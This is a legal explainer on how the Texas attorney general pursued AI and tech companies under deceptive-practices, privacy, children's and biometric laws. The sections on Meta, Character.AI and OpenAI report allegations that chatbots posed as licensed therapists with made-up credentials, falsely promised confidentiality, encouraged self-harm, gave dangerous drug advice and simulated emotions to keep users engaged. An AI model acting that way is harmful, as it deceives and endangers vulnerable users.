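# How the Texas Attorney General Used Existing Law Against AI Companies Before the State's AI Act

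## The four laws and how a case proceeds

Each American state has an attorney general, a chief lawyer who represents the state in court and enforces many of its civil laws against businesses. Ken Paxton, a Republican, has held the elected post in Texas for about twelve years. From 2024 onward, his office investigated, sued and settled with companies that make AI products. Texas had no general AI law in force until 1 January 2026, so the office used four older laws, which cover deceptive trade practices, personal data, children's online services and biometric identifiers such as face geometry.

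State attorneys general long had a quiet job pursuing scams, enforcing child support and defending state agencies, as The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Republicans built the attorney general's office into a conservative machine* (2026) recounts. That changed in the 1990s, when they used consumer protection laws against the tobacco industry and Texas alone received $17 billion. The Texas office's consumer work dates largely from 1973, when the legislature passed the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), which also created the office's Consumer Protection Division, a group of lawyers and investigators (Fincher and Davis, 2016). The division sues in the name of the state and does not represent the people who complained, even when it asks a court to get their money back.

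The AI statute is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which the legislature passed in 2025 as House Bill 149. Morrison Foerster's *Texas Privacy Enforcement Heats Up* describes an early draft that would have placed duties on developers, distributors and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. The enacted law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, restricts government use of AI to identify a specific person from biometric data without consent. House Bill 149 also amended one of the older laws, the biometric law, which now exempts the training of AI systems unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual, according to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*.

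On 4 June 2024, a year and a half before TRAIGA took effect, Paxton announced a team to enforce the state's privacy laws. The Texas Tribune (2024) quoted his warning to companies that sell data without authorization or "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly". The press release, reprinted in The Katy News as *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Data Privacy and Security Initiative*, placed the team in the Consumer Protection Division and predicted that it would be among the largest of its kind in the country. *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy*, a survey by George and Newman, partners at the law firm Haynes Boone, reported that the team had more than ten lawyers by early 2025. In July 2025 the Texas Attorney General reported that the team had investigated the data practices of more than 200 companies in a year. That figure covers all privacy work, so it gives little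 idea of how much of the work involved AI.

### What each law covers

The DTPA is the general law. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA) has been in force since July 2024. The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act) has been in force since September 2024, except where courts have blocked it. The biometric law, often called CUBI, dates from 2009, and the state first sued under it in 2022.

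| Law | Conduct covered | Who may sue | Cure period | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPA | False, misleading or deceptive acts in any trade or commerce | Consumer Protection Division; district and county attorneys, for injunctions; consumers, for their own losses | None | $10,000 per violation, plus up to $250,000 if the conduct aimed to take money or property from someone 65 or older |
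| TDPSA | Businesses' handling of personal data, including privacy notices and consumers' rights to see, correct and delete data or opt out of some uses | Attorney general only | 30 days from written notice | $7,500 per violation, after the cure period |
| SCOPE Act | Digital service providers' treatment of known minors, including data sharing and parental tools | Consumer Protection Division; parents of an affected known minor, for a declaration or injunction only | None | $10,000 per violation, through the DTPA |
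| Biometric law | Capturing eye scans, fingerprints, voiceprints or hand or face geometry for a commercial purpose without notice and consent; improper disclosure, storage or retention | Attorney general | None | $25,000 per violation |

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* cut the DTPA penalty from $20,000 to $10,000 in 2019. The same penalty applies under the SCOPE Act because *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code § 509.151* treats a violation of the Act as a deceptive practice, though only the Consumer Protection Division may pursue it on that basis. A "digital service provider" is the operator of an online service, and a "known minor" is a user whom the operator knows to be under 18. According to FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, parents can also seek a court order, but they cannot seek damages, and no court may certify their case as a class action.

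The biometric law is less explicit than the TDPSA about who may sue. It provides that the attorney general "may bring an action" for the penalty, and the office's guidance, *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*, describes that authority as exclusive. The TDPSA itself makes the attorney general's authority exclusive and expressly rules out private suits.

### Choosing the law

The office usually pleads the DTPA, alone or alongside a more specific statute. George and Newman call it the office's "traditional bread-and-butter enforcement tool". It appeals to the office mainly because it is broad. A consumer who sues over a deceptive practice must show that the practice is on the statute's list, that they relied on it and that it harmed them. The Consumer Protection Division may sue over any deceptive practice if it has reason to believe that someone is using one and that a suit would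 serve the public interest. The division maintains that it need not show injury when it seeks penalties.

Defense lawyers think the state's reading goes too far. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, argue that it exposes a company to liability for old or obscure statements that no consumer relied on. They cite the November 2025 petition against the gaming platform Roblox, which quotes a blog post from 2009. Their firm represented Google against Texas, so they are not neutral, but the petition does show that the state will look that far back. TikTok has separately argued that people who use a free app are not "consumers" because they do not buy or lease anything, an issue that also matters to makers of free chatbots. An intermediate appeals court rejected TikTok's petition in January 2026, and as of February the Texas Supreme Court had not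 taken up the question.

The specific laws are most useful when a company hasn't deceived anyone. A company that describes its data practices accurately can still violate the TDPSA by refusing to delete a customer's data, or the biometric law by recording voiceprints without consent. Timing also affects which laws the office uses. When it sued General Motors over drivers' data in August 2024, it pleaded the DTPA but not the TDPSA, which had taken effect the month before.

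### The civil investigative demand

Before suing, the office normally seeks documents through a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand them over. The DTPA sets a low threshold for these demands. The division need only believe that a person may hold material relevant to an investigation of a possible violation. The demand must name the statute and section under investigation, describe the documents with reasonable specificity and set a return date. The division can also require written statements and question people under oath. In May 2026 Paxton's office sent Meta such a demand about its AI-powered glasses to find out whether the company misrepresented its use of private data, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

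A recipient can ask a district court to narrow the demand or set it aside, but must do so within 20 days of service or before the return date, whichever comes first. If the recipient refuses to comply, the division can seek a court order, and disobeying a final order is contempt. Hiding or destroying documents to evade the demand is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in county jail, or both. The office may not show the material to outsiders without consent or a court order. It may still use the material in court, but needs a judge's approval if trade secrets are involved.

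The TDPSA has its own version, with a somewhat higher bar, since the attorney general needs reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is under way. It also gives the attorney general access to the company's data protection assessment, which the DTPA does not mention. This internal document weighs the benefits of a data use against its risks to consumers, and could be revealing in the case of an AI company. The biometric law contains no investigative power, so an investigator who suspects a biometric violation has good reason to look for a deceptive statement too and proceed under the DTPA.

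### Notice and cure

Here the TDPSA is the weakest of the four laws for the state. At least 30 days before suing, the attorney general must tell the company in writing which provisions it has allegedly violated. If the company fixes the violation within that time and says so in a written statement, the state cannot sue over it. The statement must include supporting documents and confirm that the company has changed its internal policies where necessary and told the affected consumer, if it has the consumer's contact details. A company that later breaks the statement becomes liable for the penalty. George and Newman report that the office received hundreds of complaints in the law's first two months and soon opened notice-and-cure talks with numerous companies.

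The DTPA requires only that the division contact the company seven days before suing and describe the alleged conduct in general terms. The division can skip this notice if it has good cause to believe that the company would destroy records or evade service, or that delay would cause immediate and irreparable harm. A company that stops the conduct within the seven days, for example by correcting a misleading claim, can still be sued. The same rules apply to SCOPE Act cases because they proceed under the DTPA. The biometric law requires no warning.

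So a company with a data problem would much rather receive a TDPSA notice than a DTPA notice. The state can often choose which to send. If a privacy policy misdescribes what a company does with its data, for example, the same facts may support a claim under either law.

### Settlement or lawsuit

Many cases end before trial. The DTPA provides for an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise about future conduct that the parties file with a district court for approval. The assurance does not count as an admission, but if the company breaks it, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the state's case unless the company rebuts it. The state can also make repayment to customers a condition of the assurance and may reopen the matter at any time. In 2024 the office reached such an assurance with Pieces Technologies, a company that sells generative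 AI to hospitals. Neither the biometric law nor the enforcement part of the TDPSA has an equivalent, though the TDPSA's written statement of cure serves some of the same purpose.

If talks fail, the state sues, as it did with OpenAI in October 2026 under two of the four laws. The DTPA gives it a wide choice of counties, including any where the company "has done business". Bracewell and Syed observe that the office often avoids the big cities; it sued Roblox in King County, which has about 265 residents. Companies have had some success contesting where they are sued. TikTok got its cases moved from Galveston County to Travis County, home of the state capital. The television maker LG argued that the state had shown no misstatement specific to Texas. After a hearing on whether Texas courts had jurisdiction, the office dropped the case before the judge ruled, but the state remained free to file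 again.

### Injunctions and penalties

Under the DTPA, a court can order a company to stop a practice, temporarily or permanently, and the state does not have to post a bond. The state can also ask for a temporary restraining order without the company present, but judges do not always grant one. In recent suits over smart televisions, courts refused such orders against Samsung and TCL and granted one against Hisense. The court can also order compensation for identifiable victims, limited to damages from the two years before the suit. The TDPSA also allows injunctions and lets the state recover its attorney's fees. The biometric law provides only for a penalty, which is another reason for the state to plead the DTPA alongside it.

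The biometric law has the highest maximum penalty per violation. If a court found 1,000 violations, the maximum would be $25 million under the biometric law, $10 million under either the DTPA or the SCOPE Act, and $7.5 million under the TDPSA. The company would owe nothing under the TDPSA if it had cured all the violations in time. In a DTPA case, the judge or jury must consider how serious the conduct was, whether the company knew it was illegal, how large a penalty would deter a repeat, and how the penalty would affect the company, and may choose a far lower amount.

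Counting the violations is harder, because the penalty clauses set an amount for each violation but give no rule for counting them. If an AI company publishes one false claim about safety and 1,000 Texans each read it ten times, that could be one violation, 1,000 or 10,000. The DTPA ceiling would then be $10,000, $10 million or $100 million. In March 2026, a jury applying a similar law in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million at the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations.

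Texas courts have had few chances to decide how to count violations by technology companies, because DTPA cases against them tend to settle before anyone litigates the penalties, as Bracewell and Syed note. Meta and Google each agreed to pay Texas more than $1.3 billion in such settlements. The uncertain count gives the state leverage, since a company with millions of users cannot easily estimate the most it might lose at trial.

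### A new attorney general in January 2027

Paxton ran for the US Senate in 2026 and lost. Nathan Johnson, a state senator from Dallas and a corporate litigator, will succeed him as attorney general in January 2027. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG* that Johnson is the first Democrat to win the office since 1994 and plans to review cases he considers politicized. In an interview reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror as *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026), Johnson listed consumer protection among his most urgent priorities and said Paxton had neglected it.

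Paxton's office has dropped almost two dozen cases since the election. Those named in the interview were against nonprofit groups and out-of-state doctors accused of mailing abortion pills, not technology companies. The State of Texas is the plaintiff in the pending cases against AI companies, so the change of attorney general does not end them. Johnson will decide whether to pursue, settle or drop them.

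## Proving that claims about an AI product were deceptive

In a DTPA case about an AI product, the state compares what the company told people with what the product does, and it needs evidence of both. With AI, the product's behavior is usually harder to establish, because the same model can answer well a thousand times and then fail badly.

### What the state must show

Section 17.46(a) of the DTPA outlaws "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade or commerce. The Texas Legislature's published text of Section 17.46(b) lists 34 examples. Many concern matters such as odometers and going-out-of-business sales, but a few fit AI products well. A company may not claim characteristics, uses or benefits that its product lacks, or a standard of quality that the product does not meet. It also may not withhold information it knows in order to draw a customer into a deal the customer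 would otherwise refuse.

The rule on withheld information requires knowledge and intent, but the rules on false characteristics and false quality contain no such requirement. If a developer advertises its chatbot as accurate and sincerely believes it is, the state can still win by proving that it isn't. The state may also rely on the general ban alone for deception that isn't on the list.

Because the general ban is vague, the DTPA directs courts to follow, where possible, how the Federal Trade Commission and federal courts interpret a similar federal ban. The commission asks whether a claim is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choice. It also expects an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. This requirement helps the state when a company publishes a precise accuracy figure with little testing behind it,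 but much less when a company only calls its product "advanced", which most people would take as sales talk.

The state also has less to prove than a private plaintiff, because section 17.47, which authorizes its suits, does not require reliance or harm. Fincher and Davis (2016) write in *The Role of the Texas Attorney General in Consumer Protection* that, in terms of ordinary injury law, the government "generally wins on proof of duty and breach", while a private plaintiff must also prove causation and damages. Davis was a Texas deputy attorney general at the time, so this is close to an official view. The text of section 17.47 supports this view when the state seeks penalties or an injunction. When the state seeks money for customers, however, the court can order only compensation for actual damages or the return of what the company unlawfully acquired, so someone must have lost something.

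The state can also act for buyers who have no DTPA claim of their own. The DTPA's definition of "consumer" leaves out business buyers with assets of $25 million or more, which would exclude most large private hospitals. In December 2025 the state sued Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, partly over its dealings with hospitals. Bracewell and Syed point out that the petition includes a DTPA claim but never uses the word "consumers".

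### The Pieces Technologies settlement

The 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, which the office called the first of its kind, also involved software sold to hospitals. The Dallas company's software summarizes patients' condition and treatment and drafts clinical notes inside a hospital's electronic records. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At least four major Texas hospitals, which the office did not name, were sending Pieces patient data in real time.

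A model that writes such summaries can hallucinate, or produce a false statement that looks like part of the record. If it leaves out an allergy or invents a diagnosis, a hurried doctor may act on the mistake. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number.

The Texas Attorney General announced the settlement in a press release on 18 September 2024. The office began by accusing Pieces of "false and misleading statements" about accuracy and safety, but it described the investigation more cautiously, saying the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". In the release, the office gave no estimate of its own for the error rate.

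Pieces paid nothing, but it must comply for five years with the terms set out in the HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. Pieces must clearly define any metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the metric. It may not misrepresent the accuracy of its products. It must also give customers documentation on the data and models behind the product, its intended uses, its known or reasonably knowable risks to patients, and the kinds of misuse that make errors more likely.

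Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its hallucination rate was accurate. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which according to Pieces does not mention safety and deals only with how it reported hallucination rates. Those rates depended on a system for classifying errors by severity, and Pieces noted that the industry had no common system. It also said it could ask the attorney general's office to rescind the agreement after a year. The complaint about the press release seems largely fair, since the terms mostly concern disclosure. But because the case settled, neither side had to prove its claims, and whether the advertised rate was true remained unresolved.

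### How much testing the claim would need

A simple calculation can show how much evidence such a claim would need (the calculations in this part are the author's). Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result has a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

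Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. If the company checked only 10,000 and found no severe hallucinations, it could rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, 30 times the advertised maximum. If it found one severe hallucination, it would need to check about 474,000 summaries instead of 300,000 to support the advertised rate.

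Disproving the claim could take far less work. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 5,000 summaries would have only about a 5% chance of containing a severe hallucination, so if the state's expert found even one, that would be fairly strong evidence against the company. One reader could review the sample in a little over ten weeks. But if the true rate were only slightly above the advertised one, a sample of that size would probably contain no severe hallucinations.

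All this assumes that errors occur independently, that reviewers catch every one, and that the rate is per summary. The office quoted the figure without a unit. If Pieces was counting individual statements, and each summary contained 20 of them, 15,000 clean summaries would be enough. The duty to publish definitions and methods matters because a hospital can't tell what the number means without them.

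### Chatbots that pose as therapists

Proving that a chatbot has no medical license is easier than proving that its error rate is too high. In August 2025 the office sent civil investigative demands to Meta, over its AI Studio chatbot platform, and to Character.AI, which lets people talk to AI characters. The press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025), raised two main concerns. One was that chatbots impersonate licensed mental health professionals and make up qualifications. The other was that they promise confidentiality, though the terms of service show that the companies log conversations and use them for targeted advertising and algorithm development.

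To show that a chatbot claimed false credentials, the state may need little more than a transcript in which it says it is a licensed psychologist. Showing that the company made that claim is harder. Users design many of the characters on both platforms, so a company could blame the user and invoke Section 230, the federal rule that an online service may not be treated as the publisher of content provided by someone else. The state could reply that the company's own model wrote the words.

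On privacy, the state can compare the chatbot's promise with the terms of service. The companies could answer that the terms disclosed the practice, but that defense is weak if the chatbot tells a distressed teenager the opposite mid-conversation, since few users would check the terms.

The office described these as potential violations, not findings. It had announced earlier that it was investigating Character.AI and fourteen other companies over their treatment of minors and minors' data.

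### The suit against OpenAI

On 23 October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Collin County district court. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), which quotes the petition, lists two counts, one under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act. The state made no claim under TRAIGA, although that law had been in force for almost ten months. TRAIGA covers AI systems intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm or violence, and it gives companies 60 days to cure a violation. Under the DTPA the state doesn't have to prove that intent or give the company time to cure a violation.

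In the DTPA count, Texas alleges that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers and offered content unsuitable for children without adequate age checks. It also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as reliable and presents it as safe even though it promotes self-harm. Texas further alleges that ChatGPT simulates human emotions to win users' trust and keep them engaged.

These allegations require different evidence. On reliability, the state will have to address ChatGPT's longstanding notice to users that it can make mistakes. On safety, the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with what the company knew from its own testing and users' conversations. On human emotions, the alleged deception is in the chatbot's replies, so the state would have to persuade a court to treat them as OpenAI's own representations.

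Texas also cites deaths that are already the subject of other lawsuits. They include the deaths of a Texas teenager in 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly advised that kratom and Xanax were safe to combine, and of the victims of shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. These deaths would strongly influence a jury, but they also allow OpenAI to argue that the DTPA does not apply. Section 17.49(e) excludes any "cause of action for bodily injury or death", with limited exceptions for consumers' own suits. The state can reply that it is suing over false claims of safety and that the deaths are evidence that those claims were false. That reply is stronger when the state challenges specific statements about safety than when it alleges a general failure to prevent harm.

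The state wants civil penalties, attorney's fees and disgorgement, which means giving up money gained from the violations. It asks for over $1 million in monetary relief, but that is the top bracket in Texas's pleading rules, not an estimate. Disgorgement could matter more. Fincher and Davis cite a 2007 appeals court decision that let the state recover unlawfully acquired money without naming each customer or being bound by the two-year limit that applies to damages. If other courts follow it, Texas could seek several years of ChatGPT subscription revenue from Texans.

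The proposed injunction, the most ambitious part of the suit, would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas and from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed the model's safeguards and agreed to the release. The DTPA authorizes injunctions to "restrain and prevent violations" of its rules. An order to stop making a false safety claim easily fits that language, but requiring approval before every release looks more like a licensing system. A judge may ask why corrected advertising, clearer warnings or better age checks would not be enough to end the deception.

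OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). In earlier litigation over similar issues, it denied wrongdoing and said it had trained ChatGPT to respond better to signs of distress (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*). When a coalition of state attorneys general began investigating the company in June, a spokesperson promised to "engage constructively" with them (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*).

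### OpenAI and Grok

Paxton filed the suit eleven days before the Senate election. Klibanoff notes that OpenAI is a top competitor of Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's campaign. Musk's AI product, Grok, had drawn criticism because people used it to make fake pornographic images from photos, including photos of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation into Grok, while Texas had taken no action against Musk.

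In a press release explaining why it sued OpenAI, the office blamed ChatGPT for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicide, humiliating professionals, weakening users' critical thinking and addicting minors, and attributed these harms to OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". These reasons don't explain why the office left Grok alone.

The suit is weak evidence of favoritism. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over much the same harms, and eight more states sued on 14 October. Paxton had also sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox within the previous year. It is harder to explain why his office took no public step on Grok, because a civil investigative demand requires so little. The office may have been looking into Grok privately, but it had announced its demands to Meta and Character.AI.

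Critics have no obvious way to make the attorney general sue. Fincher and Davis quote a Texas court's holding that the attorney general's judgment about bringing suits "will not be controlled by other authorities". A district or county attorney could seek an injunction under the DTPA after notifying the Consumer Protection Division in writing. Otherwise, the decision passes to Johnson in January.

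### How these cases fail or stall

Technology companies have defended against DTPA claims most successfully on preliminary issues, before any court decides whether they deceived anyone. Bracewell and Syed, whose firm represented Google in one of the cases below, describe several of these defenses as they stood in February 2026.

The most powerful defense is that the court lacks personal jurisdiction. Unless a company is based in Texas, a court there can generally hear a claim only if it arises from something the company directed at the state. Pieces is in Dallas, so it could not have raised this defense. Google did, and in January 2025 an appeals court ruled in its favor. The judges found it was not enough that Google's employees had directed the allegedly misleading statements "from afar". The parties later settled that lawsuit, and in May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion over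 claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. LG made a similar argument before the state dropped its case against the company.

Netflix has since tried the same defense. Texas sued it in Collin County on 11 May 2026, alleging that it had lied about sharing users' data, according to Mealey's *Texas Sues Netflix, Alleging Data Sharing Consumer Protection Law Violations* (2026). The company's lawyers later argued that a Texas court could not judge decisions executives had made 1,700 miles away, the newsletter Next TMT reported. OpenAI and Altman are also in California, and Texas sued them in the same county, so they have good reason to make the same argument. Altman might have a better chance than OpenAI, because the state would have to tie him personally to Texas.

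A dispute over venue delays the state and takes away its choice of jury, but does not end the case. TikTok persuaded a judge to move one case out of Galveston County by arguing that a platform available everywhere does not "do business" in a county merely because some users live there. Three weeks later, the parties agreed to move the second case. OpenAI could make the same argument about Collin County, though the state might find stronger local ties there, such as business customers.

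Emergency orders are also hard to get, as the refusals in the suits against the television makers Samsung and TCL showed. The state must have good cause to believe that delay would cause immediate and irreparable harm. It would have trouble meeting that test for ChatGPT as a whole, which has been public since 2022, but it might succeed with a newly discovered danger. If a court refuses an emergency order, the state can still pursue the rest of its case.

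TikTok's argument that users of a free app are not consumers could be a more lasting problem for the state, because the DTPA also defines "goods" and "services" as things purchased or leased. An appeals court rejected TikTok's petition in January 2026, but it did not necessarily reject the argument. TikTok had asked for mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court before the case is over, and courts often refuse such requests without deciding the underlying issue.

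The state's best reply is that section 17.46(a) bans deception in "trade" and "commerce", not just deception of consumers. The DTPA defines those words to include the distribution of any "thing of value", which would seem to cover a free chatbot. But the listed practices most relevant to AI, such as false claims about a product's characteristics or quality, refer to "goods or services". If the Texas Supreme Court accepted TikTok's reading, the state might have to rely on the general ban for the free version of ChatGPT, though the list would still cover paid subscriptions.

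## Enforcing rights over personal data, profiling and biometrics

The TDPSA and the biometric law let the state act against a company even if it has deceived no one. Under the TDPSA, Texans can also tell a company to stop using their personal data for profiling that feeds into a decision about, for example, a loan or a job. This right is the closest thing in the four older laws to a rule on AI decision-making, but the exemptions remove most of it.

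### The right to opt out of profiling

Chapter 541, which contains the TDPSA, defines profiling as "any form of solely automated processing" of personal data to evaluate, analyze or predict an identifiable person's economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behavior, location or movements. A model that turns someone's spending history into a risk score easily fits this definition.

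The word "solely" makes the Texas law's definition of profiling narrower than the one in Virginia's largely similar privacy law, which says only "automated". But "solely" describes the processing, not the decision. Suppose a model scores applicants for an apartment and a manager then accepts or rejects each one. The scoring is still automated, and the right covers profiling "in furtherance of" a decision, so the better reading is that a company can't defeat the right by having a person make the final decision. A company would probably answer that once an employee adjusts the scores, the processing is no longer solely automated. There is no known Texas ruling on the point.

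The decision must be one "made by the controller", meaning the business that determines why and how to process the data. It must also lead that business to provide or deny one of the following:

- financial and lending services
- housing, insurance or health care services
- education enrollment
- employment opportunities
- criminal justice
- access to basic necessities, such as food and water

This wording leaves two gaps. A business that accepts everyone but charges some people double has arguably denied nothing, and a business that only calculates and sells scores can say that its customers make the decisions.

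Opting out of profiling also takes some effort, because people must ask each company themselves. They can set a browser to opt them out of targeted advertising and data sales automatically, but the law doesn't extend that option to profiling. A company has 45 days to respond to a request, can take another 45 if it needs them, and must offer an appeal if it refuses. The chapter gives no right to an explanation or to a decision by a human. It bars companies from punishing people who use their rights, but lets them offer a different price to someone who has opted out.

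A company may have a further defense when the customer asked for the service. Chapter 541 does not restrict steps a company takes at a consumer's request before entering into a contract, and a landlord could argue that scoring a rental application is such a step. The landlord would have to prove that the scoring was reasonably necessary and proportionate. If courts routinely accepted the landlord's argument, few applicants could opt out.

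Companies must also carry out a data protection assessment of profiling that poses a reasonably foreseeable risk of harm. The risks include unfair or deceptive treatment, unlawful disparate impact, financial, physical or reputational injury, and offensive intrusions on privacy. This duty is broader than the opt-out because it doesn't depend on the kind of decision. An advertising system that identifies likely gamblers might require an assessment even though it doesn't deny anyone anything. But the chapter doesn't expressly require a company to abandon profiling if the risks exceed the benefits, and the assessments are confidential.

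### An insurer, a bank and an employer

An insurer might use an automated score of a customer's driving to decide whether to cover them. The score evaluates behavior and movements, and insurance is on the list. But the TDPSA exempts financial institutions and data subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. Insurers typically qualify for this exemption, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Takes Action Against Allstate for Unlawful Data* points out. A separate company that calculates the score may not be exempt, but it doesn't decide whom to insure, so the driver may have no one to send the profiling opt-out to. The driver could still opt out of the sale of the data, and the scoring company would need consent to process precise location data.

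A bank's loan model is an easier case, because the TDPSA exempts the bank itself, whatever data it uses. Most other lenders are probably exempt too, since the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act treats lending as a financial activity even when a non-bank does it. The TDPSA also exempts credit reporting regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Although lending comes first on the list of significant decisions, it is hard to think of a lender that would have to honor the opt-out.

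The right doesn't cover the employer's hiring tool either. The chapter's definition of "consumer" leaves out anyone acting in an employment context, and another exemption covers data that a business processes when someone applies for a job. These provisions exclude résumé screening, even when the employer hires a vendor to do it. The right might still apply to a recruiter's model that ranks people who haven't applied, but much of such a model's data would come from public profiles, and the TDPSA doesn't treat publicly available information as personal data.

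Exemptions narrow the remaining categories as well. The law exempts hospitals and health insurers that follow the federal health privacy rules, and it exempts health records wherever they are held. It doesn't apply to state agencies, local governments, universities or nonprofits, which together make nearly all criminal justice and college admission decisions. Housing is probably the most important category left. A large commercial landlord that scores tenants with its own model would have to handle opt-out requests, but a landlord that counts as a small business under federal standards would not. The law would also cover a grocery delivery company that used profiles to turn customers away.

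The Texas office has brought no known public case to enforce the profiling opt-out alone. It may have enforced it privately, since a violation that a company cures in time may never become public. The closest public case is the suit against Allstate and its subsidiary Arity.

### Allstate and Arity

Texas sued the insurer Allstate and several related companies on 13 January 2025. WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) describes the case as the first that any state attorney general had filed to enforce a comprehensive privacy law. The state alleges that Arity, one of the related companies, paid developers millions of dollars to include its software development kit, a package of code, in apps such as Life360, which families use to see each other's location. The state says Arity chose apps that already used location so that its own collection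 would go unnoticed.

According to the state, the kit recorded a phone's position, speed and motion at least every 15 seconds. Arity used these readings to infer events such as hard braking, speeding and picking up the phone while driving. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the kit's data could not identify anyone by itself, but Arity allegedly also licensed names, phone numbers and device identifiers from the app makers and combined them with the kit's data. The combined database covered more than 45 million Americans.

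Allstate allegedly used the data in its own underwriting, and Arity sold it to other insurers. The state says insurers used it to raise premiums, deny coverage or refuse renewals. Allstate responded that drivers consent before Arity collects their data and that the practice is legal.

The TDPSA claims are against the Arity companies, which avoids the exemption for insurers. The state alleges that Arity:

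- had no clear privacy notice covering the sensitive data it processed
- processed that data without consent
- did not post the required warning that it might sell sensitive data
- did not disclose its data sales and targeted advertising, or how to opt out of them
- gave people no way to exercise their rights

The state relied on the Insurance Code's rules on unfair and deceptive practices to bring claims against Allstate itself. It also accused Arity of failing to register as a data broker.

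Law firms disagree about whether the suit concerns profiling. White & Case's *Texas Attorney General's Landmark Privacy Lawsuit Signals New Era* says the state accuses Allstate of not telling consumers that it would sell their data for profiling, and of giving them no way to opt out. WilmerHale and Frankfurt Kurnit describe the same claim as one about data sales and targeted advertising. Their version fits the statute better because the section on conspicuous disclosure mentions only those two activities. The last claim is broad enough to include the profiling opt-out, but the state can win without it because it has a much simpler argument about consent. Precise location is sensitive data under the TDPSA, so a company must get consent before processing it, and agreement to general terms of use doesn't count.

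The cure period did not keep Arity from being sued. Claims Journal's *Texas Accuses Allstate-Owned Arity of Data Privacy Violations* (2024) reports that the state sent its notice of violation on 29 November 2024, 45 days before it sued. EFF, a digital rights group that opposes cure periods, notes that Arity could have met one of its obligations by adding one sentence to its website. Getting consent would have been much harder, because Arity reached most of the people whose consent it needed through other companies' apps.

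Nearly two years later, the parties are still arguing over where the state can sue. In April 2025 a Montgomery County judge ruled that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over the parent company, Allstate Corporation, or over Arity 875, the unit that developed the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). The state appealed the ruling on Arity 875. The Texas Attorney General's Office's December 2025 filing in that appeal, *State of Texas v. Arity 875, LLC* (2025), still lists five other Allstate and Arity companies as defendants, so losing the appeal would not necessarily end the state's case.

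The appeals court heard arguments on 21 May 2026. The justices seemed divided, though the chief justice was openly skeptical of Arity's position that Paxton had to sue in Illinois (Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court*, 2026). In a good sign for the state, the same court had already accepted jurisdiction over Yelp, a California company, in a DTPA case (TCJL's *15th Court of Appeals*). There is no known ruling on Arity. Voters removed all three of the court's justices in November, according to Leggio's *Texas Appeals Court Cancels Oral Arguments in Challenge to Hemp Rules* (2026), so if they don't decide the appeal by the end of December, their successors will have to.

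### DeepSeek

In February 2025 Paxton announced an investigation of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost AI model had become popular worldwide a few weeks earlier. His office notified DeepSeek that its platform violated the TDPSA. It also sent civil investigative demands to Apple and Google, asking for their analysis of the DeepSeek app and any documents DeepSeek had submitted to get it into their app stores. The office was also investigating DeepSeek's claim that its model rivaled OpenAI's best, which is an advertising question under the DTPA.

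DeepSeek's privacy policy said at the time that the company stored users' data in China. This worried many American officials, but the TDPSA doesn't prohibit storing data abroad. The state would need to show a violation such as an inadequate privacy notice, weak security or the use of sensitive data without consent.

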